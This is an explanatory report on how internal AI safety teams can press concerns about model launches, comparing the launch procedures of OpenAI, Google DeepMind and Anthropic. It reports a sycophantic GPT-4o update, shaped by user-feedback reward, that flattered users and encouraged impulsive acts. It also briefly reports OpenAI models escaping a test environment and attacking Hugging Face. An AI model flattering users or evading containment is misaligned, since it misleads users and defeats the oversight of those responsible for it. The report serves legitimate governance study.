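# How internal AI safety teams can escalate concerns without the power to block a launch

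## What is an escalation ladder, and why does its top rung matter?

Safety staff are the employees of an artificial intelligence company who work to assess or reduce the risks of its models. Some run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Others work on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) or on usage policy. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) all employ safety staff.

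For safety staff, the critical point is a launch, the release of a model or product to users outside the company. Use by the company's own staff is called internal deployment and can begin well before a launch. Safety staff report their findings and recommend safeguards. The commercial leadership, meaning the chief executive and the executives responsible for products and revenue, then normally makes or controls the decision whether to launch.

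Safety staff can sometimes delay a launch without being able to block it. Blocking a launch means refusing it with final authority, whereas a team that can only delay a launch postpones it while someone else keeps the final decision. A team that withholds its approval for two weeks may appear to have blocked the launch, but the chief executive can still release the model on the fifteenth day.

An escalation ladder is a series of steps safety staff can take to press a concern, each of which is more forceful or has more serious downsides than the one before. At an AI company, the steps are roughly as follows.

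1. Advice: safety staff report test results and recommend safeguards, which the leadership may adopt or ignore.
2. Written objection: they put their disagreement on record, in a memo or in a formal report that the company has broken its own safety rules.
3. Appeal: they take the concern past the executive who rejected it, to the chief executive or the board of directors.
4. Delay: they withhold a sign-off or insist on finishing a test, so that the launch moves to a later date.
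5. Going public: they resign and say why, or sign an open letter.
6. Override: someone with authority over the commercial leadership refuses the launch or imposes the safeguard.

Safety staff can take the first five steps themselves, but they can only ask for the override, because that power lies with someone else, such as a board or a public authority. People sometimes skip rungs, and a researcher may resign without ever writing a memo.

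In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can respond when an organisation is going wrong. They can complain from within, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Advice, written objection and appeal are forms of voice, resignation is exit, and resignation with a public statement is both. Delay fits neither category well, since the person delaying stays and does more than talk. Hirschman observed that a complaint carries more weight when the listener believes the speaker might leave. But the people who care most about an organisation's quality also tend to leave first, so fewer people remain who would complain. A safety team that loses its most worried members over one launch will therefore argue less effectively about the next.

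### The enforcement pyramid

The idea that soft steps depend on a hard one behind them comes from the study of regulation. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) asked when a government agency should punish a firm and when it should try to persuade it. Their answer was the enforcement pyramid. The agency starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement, so most enforcement happens at the base and very little at the tip. Ayres and Braithwaite defend the pyramid's shape rather than these particular sanctions, which might suit factories and nursing homes but would not suit banks. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, an article on the same model, leaves out the widths and describes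 such pyramids as sanction ladders with coercion as the last resort.

One reason to start with persuasion is that punishment is expensive. An inspectorate that prefers to punish will, in Ayres and Braithwaite's phrase, spend "more time in court than in mines". Punishment also breeds resistance. Firms hunt for loopholes, agencies write narrower rules to close them, and managers who had meant to comply take offence and resist. Where technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules for it, an agency has to rely on persuasion anyway. Friendly inspectors also learn more. In mines and nursing homes, a safety director or head nurse would commonly take the inspector aside and point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, but inspectors who arrived looking for a fight heard little. Safety staff at an AI company have the same reason to stay on good terms with product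 teams, who are the first to know what they are building and when they plan to release it.

The rule for moving up the pyramid comes from game theory. John Scholz modelled the firm and the agency as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. A good strategy for the agency is tit-for-tat, in which it cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes the firm, and forgives it once it complies again. The pyramid replaces the single punishment with a series of increasingly severe ones. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) describes an agency raising the pressure until it gets the response it wants and easing off once it gets cooperation.

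Without escalation, a firm can benefit from stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin on firms that expect to negotiate with their regulator. Such a firm has reason to delay even cheap compliance, because delay saves money in the meantime and may win concessions. Penalties that rise over time remove that benefit. An executive who promises to add a safeguard after the launch may be making the same calculation.

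One reason persuasion works better with a severe sanction behind it is that most firms watch what happens to the worst offenders. Chester Bowles estimated from his time at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The remaining 75 percent were likely to comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. By his estimate, the severe sanction mostly influences firms that never receive it.

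Ayres and Braithwaite went further and proposed that the more severe the worst sanction an agency can impose, the more of its work it can do by talking. They had in mind a group of Australian agencies identified in a classification of 96 regulators by enforcement behaviour. These "benign big guns" had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence, yet observers described the Tribunal's method as regulation by raised eyebrows. This evidence is only suggestive, because the data could not show whether such agencies achieved better compliance than others. John Braithwaite acknowledged this in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, where he put the idea forward as tentative.

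John Braithwaite has since shifted his emphasis. The *responsive regulation* page on his website lists later studies as evidence that the approach is effective, but also describes its listening side as more fundamental than the pyramid. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* qualifies the theory more sharply, citing findings by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues that nonviolent resistance to regimes is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that a violent fringe makes a nonviolent movement less effective. The article concludes that the "benign big gun" fails as a general theory of how to regulate social action. Armed struggle is very different from a product launch, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a harsher top rung always helps.

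A sanction can also be too severe to use. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air cannot do so over an ordinary breach, because the public would not accept it. The industry knows this, so the threat is empty. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to juries that refuse to convict when they find the mandatory sentence excessive. They propose adding lesser sanctions, so that the agency has one it could plausibly use for each offence. A board that can only dismiss a chief executive has the same problem when the dispute is over two more weeks of testing.

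### Where the comparison with a regulator strains

Unlike regulators, safety staff work inside the firm, and the people they try to restrain pay them and can promote or dismiss them.

This changes who bears the burden of escalation. When an inspector moves from a warning letter to a fine, most of the burden falls on the firm. Inside an AI company, each higher rung shifts more of it to the employee who escalates, who may miss a promotion after a written objection and gives up a salary by resigning. A regulator can also return to a lower rung when the firm complies, and it keeps its powers, but an employee who has resigned can't step back down.

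Internal safety teams also find it harder to bluff than outside regulators do. The British water pollution inspectors Keith Hawkins studied in the 1980s could expect courts to impose only tiny fines, so they emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court and gave polluters the impression that the outcome was inevitable. This worked partly because many polluters did not know how weak the law was. Executives at an AI company usually know exactly who can stop a launch, because they helped write the procedure.

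Many of the firms Ayres and Braithwaite discuss employed internal compliance groups, whose position was similar to that of safety staff. These groups often knew far more than the government did. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters normally came twice a year, unannounced, and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and employees knew the date in advance. But the internal groups had no power to make management act. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a company policing itself would stop violations that cost it money and many that cost it nothing. They thought it would also accept some short-term loss to keep its employees committed to the rules, but that managers would commonly ignore recommendations that went further.

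Such staff often relied on outside regulators for leverage. One nursing home administrator, speaking of government inspectors, told the fieldworkers, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." There is also evidence that corporate safety departments exaggerate the regulator's powers to win arguments within the company. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving this leverage a legal basis. A company's compliance director would have to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the compliance group, and would be criminally liable for failing to do so. The compliance group's reports would stay confidential as long as management followed the group's advice. The director would have no veto, but management could no longer overrule the group without the regulator being told.

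Many executives respond to things other than threats, which the argument so far has left out. Executives whose corporations had been through public scandals said in interviews that they valued a good reputation for its own sake, and few of them had seen or feared serious damage to profits. Nursing homes agreed to expensive changes even where the authorities never prosecuted. Their managers said they did so because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. One drug company kept fairly high standards in a country with effectively no drug regulation. If executives at AI companies are like this, a safety researcher with a sound argument and a good professional reputation may get a safeguard adopted without any top rung. Some of those executives are researchers themselves, and presumably care what other researchers think of them.

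This is a serious objection, but the fieldwork behind it also shows its limits. Quite often, what companies did failed to match their talk of responsibility. Ayres and Braithwaite describe one kind of manager who acts responsibly until the money at stake passes some threshold, and then acts only for profit. A major launch in a close race with competitors is likely to pass that threshold. Shared values may well be enough to get a safety team's inexpensive requests accepted, while the expensive ones depend on someone having the power to insist.

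The two motives are also hard to separate. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who thinks of a way to cheat. He briefly considers that he could get into trouble with the tax office, then remembers that he is an honest man, without ever working out the odds of an audit. He decides against cheating because he is honest, but the thought of trouble prompted him to remember that.

### A worked example

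The following case is invented, and its figures stand for millions of dollars. Safety staff ask for an extra safeguard before a launch. Accepting it would cost the commercial leadership C = 20 in engineering time and lost sales. If the leadership refuses, someone above it overrides the decision with probability p, and an override costs the leadership L = 200, because the launch stops and investors lose confidence. Refusal therefore carries an expected loss of p × L. A leadership that follows self-interest alone accepts the safeguard when

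C < pL, that is, when 20 < 200p, or p > 0.1.

At p = 0.05, the expected loss from refusing is 10, so the leadership refuses. At p = 0.25, the expected loss is 50, so the leadership accepts and the override is never used.

The value of p depends on both the ability and the willingness to override. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) includes both conditions in its summary of the pyramid, which holds that gentle measures tend to bring compliance if the regulator has a severe measure in reserve and would really use it. For a board or anyone else who holds an override, ability means having the authority and hearing of the dispute in time. Suppose the leadership thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the board will be able to act before the launch, and a 0.4 chance that it will want to if it is able. Then p = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the leadership adds the safeguard. If the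 board meets rarely and safety staff have no route to it, the first figure might drop to 0.2. Then p = 0.08 and the leadership refuses, even though the board is no less willing to act. Written objections and appeals matter partly because the holder of the override learns of the dispute through them.

The board's willingness to override depends on what it would lose by doing so and what it would lose by backing down. Suppose it would lose 50 by overriding, since investors would protest and the chief executive might leave, and 30 by backing down, in risks it did not want to run and in lost authority. The board would then prefer to back down. A leadership that knows this puts p at zero, so its expected loss from refusing the safeguard is 0 × 200 = 0, and it refuses. Raising the penalty to L = 2,000 does not help, because the product is still zero. A bigger penalty may even do harm if the board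 would lose more by ordering a harsher override.

The threat must also end when the leadership complies. Roger Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, measures a threat's deterrent value as the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of the same punishment without one. Suppose the board would override with probability p = 0.25 after a refusal, but distrusts the model so much that it would stop the launch with probability 0.2 even if the safeguard were in place. Complying lowers the probability of a stopped launch by only 0.05, which is worth 10 to the leadership, and the safeguard costs 20. The leadership therefore refuses, even though p is well above 0.1. Myerson, who is writing about relations between states, adds that adversaries may prefer to fight at once if they expect each concession to bring a further demand. Safety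 staff run the same risk if they respond to every accepted safeguard by requesting another.

Shared values lower the net cost of the safeguard. If the leadership values the safeguard at 15 for its own sake, the net cost falls from 20 to 5, and any p above 0.025 is enough. If the leadership values it at more than 20, no threat is necessary.

A board that would rather back down can still change its own incentives. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) observed that one side makes the final concession because it expects the other will not, and that a bargainer can create this expectation by giving up the freedom to retreat. The board in the example might announce that it will stop any launch that lacks the safeguard. Breaking its word in public would be embarrassing, and if that makes backing down a loss of 60 instead of 30, the board now prefers the override, a loss of 50, and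 its threat is credible again. Schelling points out that a pledge of reputation works only if outsiders can see both the commitment and the outcome, so a resolution in confidential minutes does very little. He also mentions using agents whose instructions are hard to change. A board could do this by giving an officer standing orders to hold any launch without the safeguard.

The commercial leadership can use the same tactic, and often has the chance to move first. Suppose it has already promised customers a release date, and missing that date would raise the cost of accepting the safeguard from 20 to 45. Accepting is then worthwhile only if the probability of an override, p, is above 0.225, more than twice the previous threshold. If the leadership made the promise before the board heard of the dispute, the board also has more to lose from an override, because it would now mean a public reversal.

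## Who decides a launch at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic?

In the worked example, the commercial leadership's choice depended on whether someone above it could stop the launch and whether that person would hear of the dispute in time. The main public evidence on both points is in the companies' safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Google DeepMind, a committee approves model releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety official decide together. Staff at all three companies test the model and write up the results, but the companies differ in what happens to the report afterwards.

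### OpenAI: from test results to the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) contains the company's launch rules. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors).

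Each kind of risk has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets counts as High. One that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, without human help, counts as Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before launch, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

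Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at hacking and wants to release it. Staff first run automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and give it the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results into a Capabilities Report.

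The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The SAG considers the scores but isn't bound by them when it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory trials or red-teaming (experts deliberately trying to make the model do harm).

If the hacking model has reached High, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

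All of these recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk.

### How much power the Safety Advisory Group has

The SAG can't hold up a launch by declining to finish its work. Under Appendix B, leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, and the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A request for more testing therefore delays a launch only for as long as the chief executive is willing to wait.

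OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership could therefore decline to reappoint a member who has objected to several launches. Nothing public shows that this has happened, but Ayres and Braithwaite's compliance groups were in much the same position, since management controlled their careers too. OpenAI also tells the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. That makes them easier to accept, and probably discourages the group from starting with a request to stop.

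The SAG has firmer authority earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the thresholds. It also has the final say on whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear. OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release, but to an updated or distilled model (a smaller one that learns from a larger one's outputs) only if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly. If a product team describes a release as a minor update and the SAG disagrees, the SAG can bring the release into the process, but it can't decide the outcome.

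On paper, the framework constrains the chief executive by requiring that a High model "must" have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. But the chief executive, who also makes the commercial decision, has the final say on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive can also approve changes to the rules, since proposed amendments go to the SAG for a recommendation and then through the ordinary decision process.

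Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders could check the announcement most easily. The other conditions depend largely on OpenAI's own assessment, made when a rival has just launched and the pressure to follow is likely to be strong.

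### Who hears about the decision

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board is responsible for oversight. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", and it can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee could also delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved, but Appendix B doesn't mention this power.

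Appendix B doesn't require leaders to tell the committee when they reject a SAG recommendation, or to wait for the committee's view before launching. The board clearly has the authority to override them, but its chance of hearing in time depends on how much the chief executive or staff choose to tell it, and when.

Employees can check whether a launch went against the SAG's advice by asking for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework through a separate channel. For major launches, OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of the tests, the capability results and its reasoning for the decision, with redactions where necessary. This commitment doesn't cover the SAG's recommendation, so a reader of the published documents might never find out if the chief executive went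 ahead with a launch against the group's advice.

### What OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. It explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

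The newer framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing beforehand.

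The newer document adds little about who decides. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for internal use and may then be deployed, but OpenAI doesn't name the person who approves it and refers readers to Appendix B. The document does add an overseer. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, oversees systemic risk there. The framework doesn't specify whether that board could stop a European launch that the chief executive had approved. Material changes to the framework go to the Irish board and to the SSC "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them.

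The Preparedness Framework came under strain in August. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Separately, its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A procedure built around launches offers little protection against harm like this, which happened before there was a launch to decide on. The framework can cover models during development, but for those below Critical, this depends largely on OpenAI's own forecasts of the danger.

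Under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt further development of Critical models until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard, and expected to update the framework before any model reached the level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company instead paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It wrote stricter security requirements for Astra, let the work that met them continue, and kept a significant number of other Astra workloads paused. Whether this satisfied the instruction to halt depends on whether the new requirements count as the missing standard.

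In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity under the existing framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text remains the latest public account of who decides a launch.

OpenAI has changed the rules for training more than the rules for launches. Under the monitoring system it described in August, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that applies before a launch, when the Safety Advisory Group has to persuade the chief executive that a model is too dangerous.

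OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed structured safety documents for frontier reinforcement learning runs. Ideally these would become safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers would review each document, and each manager should have the right to veto the run. The reviewers would include the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for a run would also be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI had already begun to put the proposals into practice and expected to adjust them.

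A run is more likely to be stopped if several people can veto it than if only one can. Suppose three reviewers would each object to a given run with probability 0.2, independently. The probability of at least one objection is then 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. The real figure would be lower because colleagues who read the same document tend to agree, but the head of safety would no longer have to persuade anyone.

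A veto over training does not include the power to block a launch. A company can approve a training run and later disagree internally about whether to release the model, and under Appendix B the head of safety only advises on that decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review gives safety staff a fixed point at which to object earlier, when a delay still causes relatively little disruption.

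### Who OpenAI's testers report to

The SAG can only judge what is in the reports it receives, so it matters who writes them and who manages the writers. OpenAI changed both in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also described one executive in charge of both groups.

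Having one executive run both groups could help or hinder safety work. That executive can order a change to a model's training without negotiating with another department. But the executive also has models to deliver, and may settle a disagreement between a researcher and a tester before OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive hears of it.

The second change is disputed. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated this and later added OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said on 18 August that the company had not disbanded the team and had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. All of them reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.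 The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not contest the arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams each look after one area of risk. The two sides disagree about whether people who work this way still make up a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the Preparedness team since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

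One reason to prefer the new arrangement is that specialists who sit with the engineers see problems sooner. Another is that people can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them. But no single team now sees all the risks, and no one group is clearly responsible if an assessment turns out to be wrong. The SAG partly addresses this by reviewing every tracked category for each covered launch. However, its members are company leaders who depend on others to prepare the evidence, and a risk that falls between two specialist teams may not appear in anyone's report.

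Neither change altered Appendix B, so the SAG still makes recommendations and the chief executive still decides. But the changes disrupted posts that the written procedure relies on. The Frontier Governance Framework of May lists the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. By mid-August the first had left and the second had moved to other work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also listed Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, among the recent departures. New people can fill the posts, but they will usually find it harder than their predecessors did to tell a chief executive that a launch should wait.

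The August slowdown is some evidence that OpenAI can still restrain itself after the reorganisation. It is much weaker evidence about the power of safety staff, because OpenAI had not disclosed who made the decision when The Next Web wrote about it. The SAG may have recommended the slowdown, the chief scientist may have insisted on it, or the chief executive may have concluded that it was good business after a public embarrassment.

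### Google DeepMind: a committee that approves

Google's procedure begins in much the same way. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a model's ability to do machine learning research. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch significant risks at a lower level of capability.

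Google conducts a critical capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For the hacking model, staff would run "early warning evaluations" based on specific attack scenarios and compare the results with an alert threshold. Google sets this threshold below the critical level to give itself time to act. If the model reaches the threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards.

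A model that has reached a critical level also needs a safety case, which staff use to assess the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Google then decides whether that risk is acceptable, considering how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and what other public models can already do. If a competitor's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI's clause on competitors relies on the same reasoning but sets stricter conditions, including a public announcement.

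Google acknowledges that these assessments involve some subjective analysis, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Neither safety staff who argue for a delay nor executives who argue against it can point to a number that settles the matter.

Some of the most important decisions come before the main assessment. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could materially undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Low-risk external releases, for example to a few trusted testers, may skip the assessment if "the appropriate governance function" finds the risk acceptable. For misuse risks such as hacking, Google requires a judgement on deployment safeguards only before an external release, so its staff may use the model well before anyone makes that judgement.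 For models that can do advanced machine learning research, Google also requires the judgement before high-risk internal deployment. OpenAI is stricter about hacking, since it calls for safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal deployment of a model at its High cybersecurity threshold.

At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026). Products built on the models go through separate reviews, including centralised expert risk reviews and several forums for particular kinds of application. Safety staff whose concerns about a model are overruled may therefore be able to raise them again when Google puts the model into a browser or a personal assistant, where the risks are more specific.

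A forum that approves releases has more formal power than OpenAI's SAG, which only makes recommendations. How much this helps safety staff depends on who sits on the forum and how it votes, and Google's description gives neither. If most of the members are product executives, the commercial leadership in effect decides the launch. If safety staff hold seats and the forum needs consensus, they can delay a launch, and perhaps block one. The description also leaves open whether Google DeepMind's chief executive, or Google's, can overrule the forum.

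Google also has an AGI Futures Council above the forum, which brings together senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The council makes recommendations to the board and the management team on the long-term opportunities and risks of such systems, including technical safety and security priorities. It gives some directors a regular occasion to discuss safety, but Google describes it as a complement to the launch forums, and it focuses on long-term topics. Safety staff would need another route to raise concerns about an imminent launch with a director.

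Outsiders mostly learn of a launch decision after it has been made. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model against the company's critical levels and why it considered the release safe. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research. Such evaluators can give safety staff a useful second opinion, but Google does not describe them as having a say in the decision.

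### Anthropic: a safety official who shares the decision

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024 gave one safety official a part in the launch decision. The policy reached its third major version in 2026, and the roles may have changed.

Under that version, staff described a model's abilities in a Capability Report and its protections in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI later acknowledged that its own two reports parallel these. At Anthropic, the reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the official who oversees the policy, and the two decided whether to launch. The RSO's listed duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and receiving reports of possible breaches. If the two decided to launch, they shared their decision and the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit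 Trust (LTBT) before going ahead. The LTBT is separate from Anthropic's ordinary shareholders and helps choose the board. The board also had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the LTBT.

This differs from OpenAI's procedure in two ways that matter for safety staff. Safety staff had to convince one of two decision-makers, and that person's job was to reduce catastrophic risk. The board was also routinely informed before the launch, whereas OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for informing its board.

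However, the RSO was not an outsider to the commercial leadership. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can probably refuse a chief executive more easily than an employee can, because he has his own standing in the company, but he also has a large personal stake in its success. A chief executive and an RSO who have worked together for years may rarely disagree in a way that tests the procedure.

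### The three procedures compared

The table uses the distinction made at the start of the report between delaying a launch and deciding on it. The entries for Anthropic refer to the 2024 version of its policy.

| Company | Who advises | Who can delay | Who decides | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff, through reports to the SAG; the SAG, through recommendations to leadership | The SAG, by asking for more tests, for as long as leadership agrees to wait; the SSC, under the powers announced in 2024 | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Whether the board learns before launch that leadership rejected the SAG's advice |
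| Google DeepMind | Testing staff and expert reviewers; the AGI Futures Council, on long-term questions | The Launch Review forum, by withholding approval | The Launch Review forum | Who sits on the forum, how it votes and whether executives can overrule it |
| Anthropic | Testing staff, through the two reports; internal and external experts | The RSO, by withholding approval | The chief executive and the RSO | What happens when the two disagree |

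## What happens when safety staff can only advise?

Safety staff advise on every launch, because someone has to test the model and write up the results even when nobody disagrees. Concerns move to higher levels of escalation only after a disagreement. At OpenAI, even the Safety Advisory Group's formal recommendations are advice, since the chief executive can reject them.

### How advice reaches a decision

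A test result has the most influence when the company has agreed beforehand that a bad score stops the launch. OpenAI calls such tests blocking evaluations. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the blocking evaluations for ChatGPT updates mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop launches. A tester who wanted to delay a launch over a bad deception score therefore first had to persuade people that the score mattered.

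Safety staff can also recommend a safeguard. Leaders find this easier to accept than a request to stop the launch, because the launch can still go ahead, so much of the pre-launch argument is likely to be about which safeguards to add and whether they are enough.

Informal warnings are the weakest kind of advice because no specific person has to reply and the warning may leave no record. For example, a tester might mention that something about the model seems wrong, or an investigator might urge a manager to call the police.

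Outsiders rarely see how leaders respond to safety advice. When leaders follow it, the result looks like an ordinary product decision. When they reject it and nothing goes wrong, nobody has much reason to mention it. If leaders accepted 80 of 100 warnings, and two of the 20 they rejected preceded a public disaster, the public would hear about only those two and might conclude that leaders never listen. The best-documented real cases became public through apologies, leaks and lawsuits. They show how advice fails, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

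### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. The update OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause was in the training. During reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's answers, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

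Before the launch, experienced model designers talked to the new version in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the designers did not explicitly name it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test in the launch review measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the review did not yet include their work.

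The other evidence favoured a launch. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI considered holding back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but decided to launch. A week later it called the decision "the wrong call".

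The A/B test was weak evidence about the testers' concern, because users' approval is a poor way to detect a model that tries too hard to please them. Suppose that 10 percent of updates have a serious flaw in behaviour, and that testers feel something is off in 80 percent of the flawed updates and 30 percent of the sound ones. When testers report that feeling, the probability of a flaw is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23 percent. If flawed and sound updates do equally well with users, a good A/B result doesn't change that probability. If users enjoy the flaw, a good result should raise it slightly.

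The same invented figures also partly support OpenAI's decision to launch. On those figures, an update is probably fine even when testers say it feels off, and a company that cancelled every such update would cancel many sound ones. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what the testers had noticed.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and monitored early use and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

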